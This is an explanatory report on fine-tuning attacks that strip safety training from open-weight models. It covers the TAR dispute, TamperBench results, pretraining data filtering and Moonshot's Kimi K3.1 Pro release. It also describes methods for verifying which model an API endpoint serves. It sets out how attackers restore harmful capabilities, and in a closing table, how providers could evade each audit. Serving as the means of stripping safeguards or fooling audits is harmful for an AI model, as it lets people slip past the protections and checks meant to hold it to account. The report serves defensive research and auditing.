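An attacker with a 1 in 5 chance per attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Averages over many attacks are misleading because an attacker needs only one attack to work. If 24 of 26 attacks left a model's accuracy at the guessing rate of 25% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be 28%. Qi and colleagues also point out that most of TAR's test attacks in biosecurity used the same fine-tuning method with different settings.

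Prompt format also affected the scores. The first published TAR model scored near chance on WMDP in the benchmark's usual format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues used Llama's standard chat format. A second version fixed this but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Fine-tuning the second version on the harmless text on which TAR was designed to preserve performance also restored much of its biosecurity score. That text should not have taught the model the missing knowledge, so it was probably still in the weights. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked largely by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable.

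Training open-weight models to resist modification may still be useful, and one proposal is to make claims about these safeguards like those made for safes. A safe's rating may certify that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer would likewise state which changes to the weights a safeguard withstands and for how long.

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in an updated version of their paper. They had found dangerous text in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities, which explained the first model's weakness to the chat format, and they trained new models on clean data. They traced the shuffling problem to a software library that replaced their random seeds with a default, so the tests had used only example orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing this, they confirmed that results at 1,000 steps vary, but said that nearly all the attacks still gave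 consistent results for 500 steps. An early description of TAR had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

The reply narrows the disagreement but does not settle it. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that protection is weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that the training did not simulate, and an attacker can choose those.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test so that developers don't choose their own attacks. It cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

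TamperBench measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, from 0 to 1. For each model and attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because a damaged model can comply with every request and still give useless answers. Without the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on that test from 59% to 18%.

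The tests covered nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. At least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, a larger model was no more resistant. The same attack raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already defended. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, the clearest improvement of the five, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on general knowledge, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. TamperBench tests refusals, whereas TAR's strongest original results concerned dangerous knowledge, so its developers had not optimised it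 for this test.

Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences changed the average result by no more than 0.04 on the two models trained to follow instructions. Two others ruined the Llama models' general knowledge without making them safe. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The defences did better against a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Booster, a defence whose settings were tuned against this attack, lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for its own use. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82.

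A May 2026 paper reaches a similar conclusion in its title, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. TamperBench's published results do not cover AntiDote, a new method that also trains against simulated attackers. As of 2026, no defence added after pretraining has withstood a determined attacker in TamperBench while leaving the model useful.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

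Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that further training can undo. A developer can avoid this problem by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing weapons-related biology texts from the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text.

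Their filter has two stages. The first looks for words on a blocklist, which they compiled by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents had too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier labels each remaining document as containing either dangerous material or only ordinary biology. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

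The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, 8.4% of the pretraining collection. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, although a filter this crude must also have removed many harmless biology texts.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as the defences O'Brien and colleagues added after training could withstand. They did not include TAR, which they considered too expensive and delicate.

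An attacker needs more data to teach a model something new than to restore something it has already learned. But 300 million tokens is only about one two-thousandth of the models' training data, so a well-funded attacker could use far more. The unfiltered model answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A larger model with more knowledge of ordinary biology might infer more of what the filter removed.

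A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt or through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text, helped against this. None of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't repair an existing model. It suits subjects that depend on specialised facts, but probably works less well for refusals, since a model can learn to write threats or fraudulent e-mails from ordinary text. TamperBench's published tests leave out filtered models, so the two lines of research still lack a direct comparison.

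### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied a partial version of this idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model far larger than those in the research. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

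Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from this later training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed it from the mid-training data and from the reinforcement learning tasks, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was therefore still in the weights.

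Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material took away 9.5 of the 57.2 points the new training would otherwise have added, or about a sixth. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Much of the gain probably came from general coding skills, which Moonshot kept. Finding and exploiting a software flaw uses many of the same skills as writing software, so hacking may be harder to filter out than the biology in *Deep Ignorance*.

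Without the cut, K3.1 Pro would have ranked above DeepSeek's open model on this test. On ExploitBench, another hacking test, ITHome lists the released model at 74.7, against 91.0 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54.4 for the open model GLM-5.3. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the released model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark despite the removal.

No known test shows whether K3.1 Pro resists later fine-tuning. Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released, so it does not show how much training an attacker would need to recover the missing points or go beyond them. The results from *Deep Ignorance* don't answer this question either, because those models were not trained on the filtered material at any stage.

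Kimi K3.1 Pro's size makes it hard to modify in practice. ITHome puts its files at about 5.6 TB, or 1.4 TB at 4 bits per weight, so even the 4-bit version would fill about 30 graphics cards with 48 GB each. Fine-tuning would need even more memory. But the licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so only one group has to do the work before others can use the modified version.

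Other Chinese developers are making similar decisions after their government proposed restricting exports of AI tools for cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3, instead reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, so outsiders can't fine-tune their own copy of the full version.

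## Testing from outside which model an endpoint runs

Kimi K3.1 Pro is so large that many of its users will send requests to a company that runs it for them. That company could alter the model or run a smaller one without telling its customers, who see only the text that comes back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider advertises one model but uses another, on purpose or by accident, such as an 8-billion-parameter model in place of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

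A provider can also compress the weights to save money, and an intruder who reached vLLM's /update_weights path could replace them without the provider knowing. Hardware attestation can help customers check which model is running, if their provider offers it. Other customers can compare the endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy, or ask the provider for evidence that someone with the same weights can check.

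### Comparing samples of answers

One answer proves little, because a model picks its tokens partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers instead. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the endpoint and to a reference, usually the published weights on the auditor's own machine. A kernel, which is a function that scores how alike two items are, then compares the answers to each prompt in pairs. Their kernel gives the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. The auditor calculates

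distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is near 0. If instead reference answers match each other at 20% of positions, the endpoint's answers match each other at 28%, and answers from different groups match at 18%, the distance is 0.20 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12.

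To find out whether chance could explain that distance, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them into two groups at random and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original one. If 4 splits in 1,000 do so, the p-value is 0.004, and an auditor with a threshold of 0.01 would conclude that the two original groups come from different distributions.

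In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected 42 steps of fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia. This suggests that fine-tuning for one purpose also changes a model's answers to unrelated prompts, which is useful for catching a dishonest contractor.

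Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as genuine, and 11 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but this does not mean that Perplexity was running another company's model. Its answers varied unusually little, which a change in the sampling settings could cause. When asked to continue a paragraph that ended in a book title, it gave the same publisher and year in all three published samples. Every endpoint from Together AI passed. Liang co-founded that company, but the researchers report that no provider saw the results before publication.

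### Resellers and partial substitution

A later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested three services that resell cheap or unrestricted access to commercial models. Between September and December 2025, it checked eight models on each service by fingerprinting, which sends chosen prompts and matches the answers against a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. On two services, "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

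In four of the eleven mismatches, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer relative of the advertised model. Such a substitution would save a reseller little money, so some mismatches may be routing mistakes or fingerprinting errors. When the researchers ran endpoints with known models, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

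All three services appeared from their fingerprints to run the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts once each, then uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how improbable each answer is:

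score = (improbability of the answer − improbability expected of the model's own answers) / standard deviation

Another model's answer often includes a few words that the claimed model would hardly ever choose, which gives the answer a high score. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore adjusts the assumed temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, until the scores centre on zero. The endpoint fails if too many answers still score above 3. In the four test set-ups, the limit ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

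The test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. Gao and colleagues' test, recalibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never detected a 10% substitution in the short-answer trials.

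API-TAIL had trouble detecting closely related models. In one case, the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model on its developer's own platform. On long answers, the test caught the substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. Three Qwen endpoints that openly served 4-bit weights also passed nearly every audit. A customer who wants to know whether a provider has compressed a model therefore needs a more sensitive method.

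### Recomputing a sample of the provider's work

The provider can save a small amount of evidence while it generates an answer, and a checker with the same weights can later recompute a random sample. Checking takes less computing time than generating because the checker already has the complete answer and can process all the tokens in a single prefill, without running a decode step for each one.

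Computers running the same model on the same prompt can get different results, because GPU rounding varies with the hardware and the grouping of requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. Comparing ordinary hashes of the model's internal numbers would therefore be useless.

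Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use evidence that tolerates rounding:

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the output of the model's last hidden layer, which is 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, and picks out the 128 largest and their positions. Rounding affects large numbers least.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through all 128 points, and stores this in 258 bytes. Storing the full output for all 32 tokens would take 262 KB.
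3. The checker runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model and finds its own 128 largest numbers.
4. It rejects the evidence if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, which sets a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 exponents. Runs with a different model differed in at least 125, and a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, so TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. It added 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider, and a check took 81 milliseconds. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports detection rates of 82.6% for TOPLOC and 96.0% for its own method on its own set of attacks. Ong and colleagues say their method, TOPLOC, may not reliably detect 8-bit weights or slight fine-tuning.

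It also has a more basic weakness, since the evidence shows that the right model processed the text but not that it generated it. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, run the large one over it once to produce valid evidence, and avoid most of the compute-heavy decoding.

Token-DiFR, one of the two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, removes this opening by checking the choice of tokens. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, a starting number that determines all the random numbers used in sampling. At each position, the checker calculates for every possible token

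token's total = model's score for the token + temperature × random number from the seed

The answer should contain the token with the highest total. If the provider's token is different, the checker records how far that token's total falls below the highest. Honest machines agreed on more than 98% of tokens, and the shortfalls were usually small, so the checker can average them over a batch and compare the result with the normal range.

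Token-DiFR separated 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed about 1,000 at a 1% false-alarm rate. Compressing the KV cache to 8 bits, a subtler change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On a mixture-of-experts model running on several kinds of GPU, the standard version of Token-DiFR could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. Activation-DiFR compares compressed internal activations, as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens but cannot check where the text came from.

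A checker can replay only a sample of the work. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a model with the help of untrusted computers, used TOPLOC to check their work, paid for valid batches and penalized invalid ones. The computers' owners could not predict which batches the project would check. If a checker replays 1% of batches at random and always recognizes a bad one, a provider who cheats on 300 batches has a 95% chance of getting caught.

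Checking would be simpler if the same model always gave the same output for the same input. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang now offer modes that keep batching from changing the output, and the paper proposes a way to do this with less overhead. A checker with identical hardware and software could then test whether outputs match exactly, but customers rarely have the same machines as their provider.

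### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could let a customer check that an answer came from a particular model without having the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the prompt.

These proofs are still far too slow for ordinary use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. For Llama-2-13B, Karvonen and colleagues give 803 seconds per run. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take more than 18 days.

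*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reached 70 billion parameters by proving only part of the computation. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, committed to the numbers passing between them and proved five. This took 21 minutes on a machine with 2 TB of memory. The five are always the first and last chunks plus three of the other 161, so if one of those 161 is false, an audit has a 1.9% chance of selecting it. An auditor would need 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of finding the same fault. The method also proves an integer version of the model, which in one test chose the same next token as the original at about 85% of positions. It doesn't hide the weights, so it is not a true zero-knowledge proof.

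Even a complete proof of which model gave an answer can be misleading when the weights are secret. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can pad a small model with weights that do almost nothing, commit to the padded model, and truthfully prove that this "large" model gave the answer.

### How a provider could evade each test

| Method | What the checker needs | Amount of evidence | Smallest change it has detected | How a provider could evade it |
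|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted copy | About 250 answers | 42 steps of fine-tuning, about half the time | Use the real model for recognized test prompts |
| API-TAIL | The weights | 200 answers | Another model writing 5–10% of answers | The same, or substitute a close relative |
| TOPLOC | The weights and the provider's evidence | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | A short hidden instruction | Write with a small model and run the large one over the text |
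| Token-DiFR | The weights, the sampling method and the seed | 300 to several thousand tokens | An 8-bit KV cache | Cheat only on requests without a shared seed |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights | Minutes of proving per run | Any false step in a part that it proves | Cheat in an unproved part, or pad a small model if the weights are secret |

The main weakness of tests that use only an endpoint's answers is that the provider can recognize them. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) describes a provider that spots the test queries, answers them with the original model and serves other users a modified one. Some tests deliberately use prompts whose answers change when the model is slightly modified, and the paper argues that this sensitivity also makes the prompts easier to recognize. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that publishing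 a test's prompts lets others repeat the test but also reveals the prompts to the provider. It recommends spreading tests over different accounts, addresses and patterns of use so that they look like normal traffic.

Ordinary prompts are harder to recognize as tests, but they would probably miss a change that rarely affects the model, such as a security hole that appears only when a request mentions a certain company. Replaying a random sample of real traffic is more likely to catch such a change, because the sample may include an affected request.

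### Why a difference does not prove tampering

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues also used their method on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at a temperature of zero. At that setting the model always chooses the most likely token, so the checker needs no seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit weights, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three companies' answers differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

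Quantization can be an open and reasonable choice, and default settings also affect audit results. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the settings they counted as honest, their test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% to 99% of audits.

Faults in the software can do more damage than deliberate compression. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had kept its service from choosing the most probable tokens. For weeks, the bug made some answers worse and put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A comparison of companies serving Moonshot's Kimi K2 found that some companies' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference. The suspected flaw that GRIEF found in vLLM's cache would also change answers without changing the weights.

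Only the developer has a closed model's weights, so an outside auditor has to compare the endpoint with the developer's own service. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this cheaply by asking for one-token answers many times and comparing how often each token appears. But developers sometimes update a model without announcing it, and an honest reseller may then fail a comparison with answers collected from the developer last month. Auditors can reduce this problem by collecting answers from the endpoint and the developer's service at about the same time.

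For an open model, testers can ask the provider for its number format, chat template and default settings, and repeat the test with a reference that uses the same configuration. Only two of the nine companies in Gao and colleagues' audit had disclosed changes that would affect the model's answers. If a difference remains after the configurations match, substitution or tampering becomes more likely, though a bug could still be the cause.
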